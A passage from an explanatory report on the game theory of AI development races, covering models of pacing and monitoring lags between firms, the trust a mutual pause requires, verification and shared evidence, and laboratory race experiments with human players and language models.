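while pacing is worth 0.4. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as a mutual race. With a lag of 0.3 time units it is worth 0.382, and with a lag of 1 it is worth 0.410, so the firm cheats. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61. By then the cheat has a lead of 0.3 units, which makes its profits about 36 per cent higher than they would be in an even race.

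The longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard.

| Constant hazard | Value of a mutual race | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |

If the lag is longer than this, the firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, since both still prefer mutual pacing to a mutual race but each would abandon pacing. When the hazard is below 0.5, even instant monitoring cannot sustain pacing, and when the hazard is 1 or more, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. For this version, Fudenberg and Koh use plain Nash equilibrium, which can include threats that a firm would not want to carry out.

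These time units have no fixed length. If one unit were 30 years, the firms would discount profits at 10 per cent a year, a mutual race would add about 3 per cent a year to profits, and a hazard of 0.9 would mean a 3 per cent risk of disaster each year. Pacing would then survive a lag of up to about 18 years. If one unit were three years, all those rates would be ten times higher and the longest lag would be about 22 months, or about seven months at the lower hazard of 0.7. Each firm therefore has to learn what the other is doing sooner when profits and dangers grow faster.

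This gives firms a reason to reveal their progress, since openness can make a mutually profitable agreement last. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that third-party evaluators working inside the companies could track models before release. They would help most when the hazard is between the two cutoffs.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. That is doubtful, because companies use unreleased models internally. Fudenberg and Koh document the gap between internal and public models by citing a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and that report is about the danger from AI agents working inside companies. If internal models were dangerous too, a firm that cheated would run the risk before it earned the profits, which would make cheating less attractive. But a breach could also cause a disaster before any rival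 knew about it.

### When stopping is permanent

Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) modelled firms that cannot resume development once they stop. The model assumes that the danger comes from developing more capable systems and not from using existing ones, so the danger ends when both firms stop. The firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, a race cannot go on forever once the hazard is higher than the growth a firm gets from racing. A firm would then want to stop if its rival had already stopped, so each firm can safely stop first, knowing the other will follow. A lone slowdown fails in the September model because the rival may keep racing, but a permanent stop makes the rival want to stop too.

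The effect can persist even when monitoring is very slow. In one example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard is 1. Each firm gets 10 per unit of current profit if both stop, compared with 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops without its rival ever finding out gets 0.74. If the rival finds out after a random delay, stopping first is worthwhile when the average delay is less than 15 time units. At that limit, the rival has only a 6 per cent chance of finding out before disaster strikes, but that is enough because a mutual stop is so valuable. With a longer average delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium.

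Even with faster monitoring, each firm would prefer to stop second, because it would gain a little extra capability after its rival stopped. Both may therefore continue past the point where they should stop. Faster monitoring reduces what a firm gains by continuing. Once monitoring is fast, doubling its speed roughly halves Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on how far past that point the firms can be expected to go.

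Better monitoring can also do harm if a firm doubts that its rival is willing to stop. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop.

- If the average delay is more than about 2.3 time units, two willing firms can stop at the same time. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long and be too dangerous.
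- If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm prefers to wait for proof. Since neither stops first, both race until disaster strikes.
- If the delay is less than about 0.56, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undermine an agreement, while a larger improvement would strengthen it. The example is extreme, since few governments would sign a treaty with a rival they thought 92 per cent likely to ignore it.

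A permanent stop is a strong assumption, because a firm that halts a training run can start another. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume, the threat of a renewed race might lead them to stop earlier, but similar threats could also keep a race going longer.

The assumption about when danger ends is just as important. *Racing to Ruin* also considers a danger that stays at the same level after both firms stop, so stopping only prevents it from growing. Suppose α is 0.5, r is 0.1, and continued development raises the hazard by 0.15 per unit of time. By the paper's formula, tied firms would stop if the hazard were already 0.1, but would keep racing if it were 0.9, because they would have little future left to protect. If a severe danger had stopped growing, the firms would never stop racing. In the September model, greater danger favours pacing because a pause eventually makes the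 firms safe. Without progress on safety, a pause would lose much of that appeal.

### Two firms, steady safety research and a known risk

Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on both firms knowing the hazard and agreeing about it. Suppose one firm thinks the hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks 0.4. The first values pacing at 0.4 and a mutual race at 0.345. The second values them at 0.4 and 0.417, so it races. Better monitoring would not change that choice, and would only show the first firm sooner that there was no point in pacing. With more than two firms, it becomes more likely that at least one of them thinks the hazard is low.

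Safety research in the model advances at a fixed speed that neither firm can change. In the earlier table, however, raising this speed from 0.5 to 0.9 is enough to make racing unstable, so firms might do better to fund safety research together than to threaten each other. Safety research might also slow down when AI development does, as some supporters of racing argue. Firms that pace themselves would then have to advance even more slowly and give up more growth to stay safe.

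Development also costs nothing in the model. If a firm had to pay more for faster progress, both racing and retaliating would be less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the discount rate is higher than the growth in profits from a mutual race. So a firm that discounted at 10 per cent a year could not expect a mutual race to raise its profits by 20 per cent a year forever.

For a contest between states, the model's most important omission is the possibility of a decisive lead. In the model, however far ahead a cheat gets, its rival can still retaliate and hurt it by racing. But a state might gain enough of a lead to disable its rival's programme, much as some strategists propose to deter a race by threatening sabotage. If a lead of 0.1 units were enough, a cheat could build it in 0.2 time units. With a hazard of 0.9, firms could keep pacing even if cheating went undetected for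 three times that long, but two states would have to catch each other before the lead became decisive, because afterwards the victim could no longer retaliate.

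## How much trust a mutual pause needs

Detecting violations quickly limits what a side can gain by cheating during a pause, but each side still has to enter the pause without being sure that the other will.

In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, the economists van Damme and Carlsson (1993) illustrate the difficulty with a bet. A person who accepts the bet wins $10,000 if someone else accepts a similar one, but loses $90,000 if the other person declines. Both accepting is a Nash equilibrium, because neither would want to decline if the other was certain to accept. Both declining, which costs them nothing, is also an equilibrium. Accepting makes sense only for someone who is at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if the two could talk first.

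A government deciding whether to pause faces a similar bet. Its required trust is how likely the rival must be to pause for pausing to be the government's best choice.

### Calculating required trust

The figures below are new calculations from the small model used earlier. Each side gets 0 from a mutual pause, 1 from winning, −1 from losing and −K from a catastrophe. If anyone builds superintelligence, a catastrophe happens with probability p.

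Racing improves a side's expected result in the contest by 1, whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, racing raises the result from 0 to 1, a certain win. If the rival also races, it raises the result from −1, a certain defeat, to 0, an even chance of winning. The improvement matters only if there is no catastrophe, so its expected value is 1 − p.

The cost of racing does depend on the rival. If the rival races anyway, the danger is already there and a second racer adds nothing to it in this model. If the rival pauses, the racer creates the whole danger, at an expected cost of pK. So if q is the probability that the rival will pause, racing costs q × pK on average, and pausing is the better choice when q is at least

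(1 − p) / (pK).

With a K of 9 and a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, this is 0.85/1.35, or 63 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Required trust, K = 9 | Required trust, K = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 12% | 81% | 7% |
| 15% | 63% | 6% |
| 18% | 51% | 5% |
| 30% | 26% | 2% |

When a government considers catastrophe 9 times as bad as victory is good (K = 9), a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium at a danger of 10 per cent, but the government would have to be certain that its rival would pause too. At the same level of danger, a government with a K of 99 would pause with very little trust in its rival.

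### Possible but fragile

A government with no idea what its rival will do might assume a 50 per cent chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is risk-dominant if it is the better choice under that assumption. In the small model, this is true when required trust is below 50 per cent, which means that p must be above 2/(2 + K).

With a K of 9, that threshold is about 18 per cent. Between 10 and 18 per cent, a mutual pause is possible but fragile. At 15 per cent, for example, a government that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race expects −1.10 from pausing and about −0.93 from racing, so it races, although both sides would be better off if both paused. With a K of 99, the fragile range runs from 1 to 2 per cent.

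John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the concept of risk dominance, ranked it below the principle that players will choose the equilibrium they all prefer. By that principle, two governments that both put the danger at 15 per cent would pause. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players already reason as a group, when the problem is to explain how separate players would come to do so.

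### Small doubts about the rival's estimate

So far, both governments have known the chance of catastrophe exactly. In practice each would have its own estimate and could only guess at the other's. Game theorists call this a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, even very small errors in the players' private estimates can force them into the risk-dominant equilibrium.

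In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) explain the result with two investors. If both invest, each gets a return of θ (theta). An investor who goes in alone gets θ − 1, and staying out pays 0. When θ is between 0 and 1, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. But if each investor sees θ with a slight private error, only one equilibrium remains. Each invests if its own estimate is above one half, which is also the point at which investing becomes risk-dominant.

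The same reasoning works against a pause. Suppose K is 9 and each government thinks its rival's estimate of the danger is equally likely to be anywhere within one percentage point of its own.

- A government whose estimate is below 10 per cent races whatever it expects its rival to do.
- A government with an estimate of 10.5 per cent sees a 25 per cent chance that its rival's estimate is below 10. It can therefore be at most 75 per cent sure that the rival will pause. It needs 95 per cent, so it races.
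- By the same calculation, every government with an estimate below about 10.8 per cent races. Once each government knows this, those with estimates up to about 11.5 per cent race as well.

The process continues up to 18 per cent. A government with an estimate of 15 per cent is certain that its rival also puts the danger above 10 per cent. It still races because the rival may worry about what the government thinks the rival thinks, and so on.

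Above 18 per cent the argument no longer applies, but a pause still isn't guaranteed. In the investment example, very good prospects make investing the best choice whatever the other investor does, so confidence spreads from there to weaker prospects, just as doubt spreads from poor prospects to better ones. Confidence has no such starting point in the small model, because a government whose rival is certain to race always does better to race too. At 30 per cent, mutual pausing and mutual racing both remain equilibria.

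This would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely. If the risk were 30 per cent with one racer and more than about 38 per cent with two, pausing would be the best choice even against a rival that was certain to race, and confidence could then spread downwards too.

Governments may not follow such long chains of reasoning, but Morris and Shin point out that a player who assumes even odds on what the other player will do makes the same choice. They treat the result as a benchmark for what happens without help such as repeated dealings and institutions, which often let players do better.

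### When one side says 5 per cent and the other 30

Estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ by much more than a percentage point. Suppose K is 9 for both governments, but one puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

The first government gains 0.50 by breaking a mutual pause, by its own estimate, so it races whatever its rival does. The second would pause if it were at least 26 per cent sure that its rival would too, but it races if it knows what the first believes. Both still prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, which by their own estimates is worth −0.45 to the first and −2.70 to the second. They would be in a stag hunt if both held the average of their estimates, 17.5 per cent, but each acts on its own estimate.

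The second government has much more to gain from a pause, so it could offer the first a concession that applies only if both pause. A concession worth slightly more than 0.50 would make the pause an equilibrium, but the first government would still need to be almost certain that its rival would pause. A concession worth 1 would lower the trust it needs to about 66 per cent.

New evidence could also persuade the first government that the danger is greater. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a rule that can be used to work out how far its estimate has to rise. When two players have different payoffs, the rule takes what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A mutual pause is therefore risk-dominant only if the levels of trust the two governments require add up to less than 100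 per cent. If the second government's estimate of the danger stays at 30 per cent, the first's has to rise from 5 to about 13 per cent.

Raising the second government's estimate to 50 per cent would lower that figure only from 13 to about 11. Warnings that further alarm supporters of a pause therefore do little to make it stable unless they also convince the least worried government.

### More rivals

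A pause among several countries may fail if any one of them breaks it. Suppose a government needs to be 63 per cent sure that all of its rivals will pause. If it has five rivals whose decisions are independent, it must be about 91 per cent sure of each, because multiplying the five probabilities together gives about 0.63. With ten such rivals, it must be about 95 per cent sure of each.

The confidence needed depends heavily on whether the five choose independently. If they would all make the same choice, perhaps because they follow one powerful ally, 63 per cent confidence in that ally would be enough.

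The trust needed also depends on whether one breach ends the pause. If the other countries could stop a single cheat before it reached superintelligence, but not two, the government would need only about 75 per cent confidence in each of the five. A cheat is easier to stop if it is far from superintelligence when the pause begins.

A new entrant can upset an agreement that was barely good enough. If a sixth rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all six do so falls to about 50 per cent. To offset this, the government would have to be 95 per cent sure that each of the original five will hold back. If chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to train powerful systems with less computing power, new entrants become more likely the longer a pause lasts.

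Elections, coups and successions create a similar problem. A president who puts the danger at 30 per cent may be replaced by one who puts it at 5 per cent, so trusting the first gives a rival little reason to trust the second. If the rival sees a 40 per cent chance of such a change before the pause has achieved its purpose, it can be at most 60 per cent sure that the pause will last. That doesn't oblige it to race now. An election is public, unlike a secret change of policy, so a rival that could restart its own programme quickly enough could wait for the result.

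Van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt paper suggests that these political risks do less damage than doubts about the danger itself. In one version of their model, each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare that is too good to pass up. The hunt can still be an equilibrium if the chance that nobody meets one is high enough. The 91 per cent above comes from the same calculation.

In the other version, all the hunters are unsure how many hares the forest holds, and each makes a slightly different estimate. If the hunt needs everyone, six hunters will hunt the stag together only when a hare is worth less than a sixth of each hunter's share of the stag. With two hunters, the limit is a half. If joining five racers were as tempting as joining one, the danger needed for a robust pause would rise from 18 to 40 per cent when K is 9. That overstates the rise, because each racer's chance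 of winning falls as others join, but it is clear enough that a pause among more rivals needs a greater danger.

### Reassuring a suspicious rival

International-relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains that states that wish each other no harm arm themselves for safety, which makes the others less safe, so they arm too. A government might stockpile AI chips during a pause in case its rival cheats. If the stockpile cut the rival's trust from 70 to 60 per cent when the danger was 15 per cent, the rival would start racing, which is what the stockpile was meant to guard against.

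Scholars called offensive realists think states cannot escape this trap. They argue that no government can be confident of another's intentions, so each has to plan for the worst. In the small model, a government that does so places no trust in its rival and never pauses unless catastrophe is certain.

Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, disagrees. In his models, trust is the probability that the other state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can prove themselves by taking risks that untrustworthy ones would not.

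Yoder and Haynes give an example with two kinds of state. Either kind gets 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if it cooperates but the other side does not. A trustworthy state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other side does. For an untrustworthy state, these last two payoffs are reversed. If the states meet only once, a trustworthy state should cooperate only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other is trustworthy.

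Suppose a state is only 20 per cent sure that its rival is trustworthy, but the two can hold a trial round first. With these payoffs, the trial works if its stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of those in the main round. If the stakes are smaller, an untrustworthy state will cooperate in the trial to cheat later, and if they are larger, a trustworthy state won't take the risk. At 10 per cent trust, the stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears.

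Two governments could use a joint halt of a few months as a trial. It would be evidence of their intentions only if a government that meant to race would lose a lot from even a short halt, and if each could see that the other had stopped. When Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory of reassurance in a laboratory, cooperative gestures built trust, but less than the theory predicts, especially between players who began with little trust.

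A state can be untrustworthy in this sense without being aggressive. A government that sincerely estimates the danger at 5 per cent also prefers racing alone to a mutual pause. A trial could expose that preference, but only new evidence about the danger would change it.

### What verification adds

Promises are a poor substitute for a gesture that requires a sacrifice. Morris and Shin show that talk can let players reach the outcome they both prefer if neither would gain by persuading the other to cooperate and then not cooperating itself. An AI race doesn't meet this condition. When the danger is 15 per cent, a racer's payoff is −0.50 if its rival pauses and −1.35 if the rival doesn't, so a government that intends to race has a strong reason to promise that it will stop.

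Inspections are more informative because a racing government cannot pass them so easily. Suppose a government is 40 per cent sure that its rival will pause, and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme. If they find nothing, its confidence should rise to 77 per cent, which is enough when the danger is 15 per cent. The table shows the chance of discovery that inspectors would need at other levels of danger, again with a K of 9.

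| Chance of catastrophe | Required trust | Lowest chance of detection that makes a clean report enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough | None is enough |
| 12% | 81% | 85% |
| 15% | 63% | 61% |
| 20% | 44% | 17% |
| 30% | 26% | No inspection needed |

Verification therefore helps most in the middle of the range. At 5 per cent, the agreement needs penalties or payments as well.

Inspectors can also raise false alarms. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of accusing an innocent rival, ten independent inspections have a 65 per cent chance of doing so at least once. A treaty would need some way to check an alarm before anyone acted on it.

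It is uncertain how well inspectors could do in practice. Visible data centres and the proposed reporting chips do not yet amount to a working inspection system, and in May 2026 Roussel and colleagues still listed the lack of ways to verify AI agreements as a practical obstacle. In the small model, that obstacle matters much less when the danger is 30 per cent than when it is 12 per cent.

### Evidence that both sides share

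A government can learn what its rival is doing through verification, and what its rival believes through shared evidence. If both governments study the same report putting the danger at 15 per cent, and each knows that the other accepts it, neither has to worry that the other's private estimate is below 10 per cent. The unravelling described above then cannot start.

Morris and Shin show that this depends on how much the players rely on private information. The two investors, for example, can coordinate either way when θ is between 0 and 1. If a public estimate of θ typically errs by 0.1, Morris and Shin's formula implies that only one outcome is still possible if the private estimates typically err by less than about 0.034. With less accurate private estimates, the investors rely more on the public one, and for some values of it, joint investment becomes possible again even where it is not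 risk-dominant.

Governments with excellent secret assessments of AI risk might therefore find it harder to coordinate than governments that rely on a shared scientific body. Public assessments can also work against a pause. If K were 9 and a joint report put the danger at 8 per cent, each government would learn that the other was about to race.

### Making victory matter less

The remaining way to make a pause easier is to reduce the trust it needs. Suppose the rivals agreed in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence, so that winning was worth 0.5 and losing −0.5. At a danger of 15 per cent and a K of 9, the trust required would fall from 63 to 31 per cent. A pause would become possible at a danger of about 5 per cent instead of 10, and risk-dominant at 10 instead of 18.

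Protecting only the loser would also lower the trust required. If losing were worth 0 and winning still 1, required trust would be 46 per cent. But if leaders saw defeat as no better than the catastrophe, it would be 89 per cent. A deal to share the gains reduces the trust needed during the pause, but each side would still have to trust the winner to honour its promise afterwards.

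## What people and language models do in experimental races

A player that knows the payoffs and cares only about its average result can use required trust to decide when to pause. People who play such games for real money often behave differently.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them at random and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In all, 340 people finished the experiment.

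In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, so "safe" meant slower development, not a pause. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Two safe players got 1 point each for the round, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

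The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so races averaged about nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

The winner also risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. After each round, each player could see the other's choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

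### What the payoffs recommend

The table gives the expected points for players who always choose safe or always choose unsafe. The payoffs come from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas, and the last column is a new calculation.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only I am unsafe | Both unsafe | Only I am safe | Game | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No amount is enough |
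| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% |

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual unsafe play is the only equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, mutual safe play is also an equilibrium, and above 92.1 per cent it is the only one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51.5 per cent, but none of the three groups played in that range.

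The participants could change their choices during the race, which makes restraint harder to sustain. If one player always chooses safe and the other chooses unsafe once and safe after that, the second player finishes half a step ahead and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the second player's risk of a setback is only 10 per cent, and their expected score is about 99 points instead of 59. Small breaches are tempting for much the same reason as in Polborn's model.

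Fernández Domingos and Han also consider players who copy their rival's previous choice. Among the four simple strategies they compare, starting safe and then copying is the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. But a player using a strategy outside that set could exploit a copier by staying safe for four rounds and then switching permanently to unsafe. The copier responds one round late and stays half a step behind, so the other player always wins. The four safe rounds also help to limit that player's risk of a setback. By the same payoffs, this strategy is worth about 64 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout.

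### What the players did

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. (A caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary figures and the regressions support the one reported here.) The lowest-risk group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate gap. Fernández Domingos and Han added the lowest-risk group after seeing how the other two had behaved.

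The main preregistered prediction was that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but the difference was close to zero. In the simplified game, raising the figure from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the required trust from 68 to 3 per cent, so a player who followed the payoffs should have found safe play far more attractive.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. Take a player who had just chosen safe, was level with the rival and had a 50 per cent chance of choosing unsafe next. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, that chance rose to about 65 per cent.

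The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, being one full step behind would raise a player's chance of unsafe play from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent. A single unsafe choice by the rival opens a gap of only half a step, which would raise the chance to about 54 per cent. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. When players had just chosen unsafe themselves, those who were ahead tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns do not establish cause and effect. The results are compatible with models in which a player who is behind cuts corners to catch up, but they do not strongly support those models.

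To measure attitudes to risk, the experiment had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose riskier gambles were not detectably more likely to develop unsafely. This counts slightly against the idea that risk-averse players show more restraint, but the riskiest gamble could pay only £1.40, and caution about such sums may have little to do with caution about a national disaster.

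The setback in this experiment also differs greatly from a shared catastrophe because it affects only the winner. A player has no reason to fear a rival's recklessness except that the rival might win. The loser keeps its earnings, but they are tiny. Someone who always plays safe against a rival who never does expects 5.4 points, while the rival gets about 122 if it escapes a setback and 0 if it doesn't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that corresponds to an enmity of about 0.96, which means that losing was almost as bad for the players as disaster. People who thought a catastrophe would be far worse than losing might have behaved more carefully.

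### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

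The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table shows the share of unsafe choices for people, counted from the second round on, and for the five models for which Pham and colleagues report this breakdown.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
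| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 had the sharpest response. It chose unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Similar averages can hide different behavior. GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate was only two points below the human one, but a rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice and of little use in predicting the model's. Pham and colleagues also sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People's races appeared in all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A simulation that used one model for every government would therefore miss most of the variety among human players.

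The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the company's executive that set the executive's appetite for risk at one of six levels. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. A researcher who uses a model to stand in for a cautious leader may therefore learn mainly how the model responds to the word "cautious".

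It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a choice would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. A newer and larger model might do far better, but the paper doesn't report the same test for any of the seven.

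The races with three to five players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as the group grew. Because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, these results can't show whether more rivals make a race more dangerous.

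Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing unsafe 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading. With descriptions that favoured risk, it chose unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because a company that takes more risks is more likely to be in the lead.

### Settling for the safer result

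The payoffs at a maximum risk of 60 per cent are those of a stag hunt, a game that economists have studied in laboratories for decades. The best-known experiments, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), used a group version in which the least committed member determines what everyone can achieve.

In an invented example, each person chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Each person earns 7 if everyone chooses 7 and only 1 if everyone chooses 1, but both results are equilibria. If one person chooses 1 while the rest choose 7, the rest lose 5 each. Suppose a player expects every other person to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that nobody will choose 1. With one partner, the player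 needs to be 50 per cent sure of that partner, but in a group of fifteen, the player needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the others.

van Huyck and colleagues found that large groups consistently failed to reach the best result. Their choices soon fell towards the lowest effort, even though everyone preferred the equilibrium with the highest. This is discouraging for a pause that any one of many countries could ruin, but less so for a pause between two.

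Experiments with other stag hunts have had mixed results, and economists disagree about what drives them. Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, emphasised how much a player gains by choosing the better reply to the other's action rather than the worse one. A later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, varied that gain while holding constant the spread of one choice's payoffs relative to the other's. The gain then made no difference, but changing the relative spread sharply affected how often people chose the safer, risk-dominant option.

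Experience with similar games can help players coordinate. When Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar stag hunts, play converged on the better equilibrium if a convention emerged. Rival governments might build such a convention through smaller agreements, but they would have few chances to practise a halt to superintelligence.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

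Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, for an experiment with a shared disaster and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips to protect the group, the first ten for 10 cents each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

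The game is a stag hunt. If each of the ten students buys 15 chips, they each pay €6, get €7.50 back and avoid the disaster. A student who buys none saves the €6 but loses €15 in the disaster and 75 cents in other benefits, so nobody gains by cheating. But if nobody else buys chips, no student can prevent the disaster alone.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and it was chosen by spinning a wheel after the students had paid. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. Including the 5 cents that every chip pays, this is worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the whole group. The expensive chips cost €1 each, so the group does better if everyone buys all their chips, but each student does better by not buying the expensive ones. The uncertain threshold therefore changes the game from a stag hunt to a prisoner's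 dilemma.

Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, which could be anywhere between €10 and €20. Ten groups played each version.

| What the group knew | Average chips bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided disaster |
| Threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 avoided disaster |
| Loss only | 77 | All 10 suffered disaster |
| Neither | 80 | All 10 suffered disaster |

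When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one student bought far fewer than they had pledged. When the threshold was unknown, at least three quarters of the students broke their pledges. Attitudes to risk had no discernible effect here either.

These results support the argument that fear of a shared disaster can make restraint stable, even without penalties. They also show that restraint depends heavily on a clear limit. An agreement to develop AI up to the edge of danger would resemble the game with an unknown threshold, because each developer could go a little further and assume that this step probably wouldn't cause the disaster. A complete halt gives both sides a clearer limit, although they may still disagree about whether they need to stop there.

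The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation is less reassuring for AI, because even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Governments disagree about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all, which is a more basic doubt than any the students faced.

Scientists may not need to locate the threshold exactly for cooperation to succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if uncertainty about the threshold was below a certain level and fail if it was above, and their experiments strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, that level is a range of about 16 chips. If students knew that the threshold was between 143 and 157, for example, each expensive chip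 would reduce the buyer's expected loss by more than it cost. Research that narrows the range only from 100 chips to 50 might therefore change very little.

According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they know that a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when they face only gradual harm. The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the probability of each possible threshold also helps. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites one study in which groups did better with this information and another that found no significant effect.

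### From small stakes to states

The rates in these experiments, such as the 56 per cent of the time that people chose unsafe development when the prize was £2, are almost useless for estimating how likely a government is to race. Nobody could lose more than a modest sum, so the experiments did not test what people do when they regard catastrophe as 9 or 99 times as bad as victory is good.

Governments also differ from the participants in the race experiment, who were strangers with two minutes for each choice and no way to negotiate. Governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and months to talk, which might help them reach the better equilibrium, but their armies, old grievances and domestic opponents might make it harder.

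Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because the researchers set the payoffs and changed one thing at a time. In the race, players often chose unsafe development even when mutual safety was an equilibrium in the simplified game. In the threshold experiments, strangers who could talk usually protected the group when they knew the exact threshold. Theory alone does not establish that players will reach a stable agreement, or that an agreement without penalties must fail.

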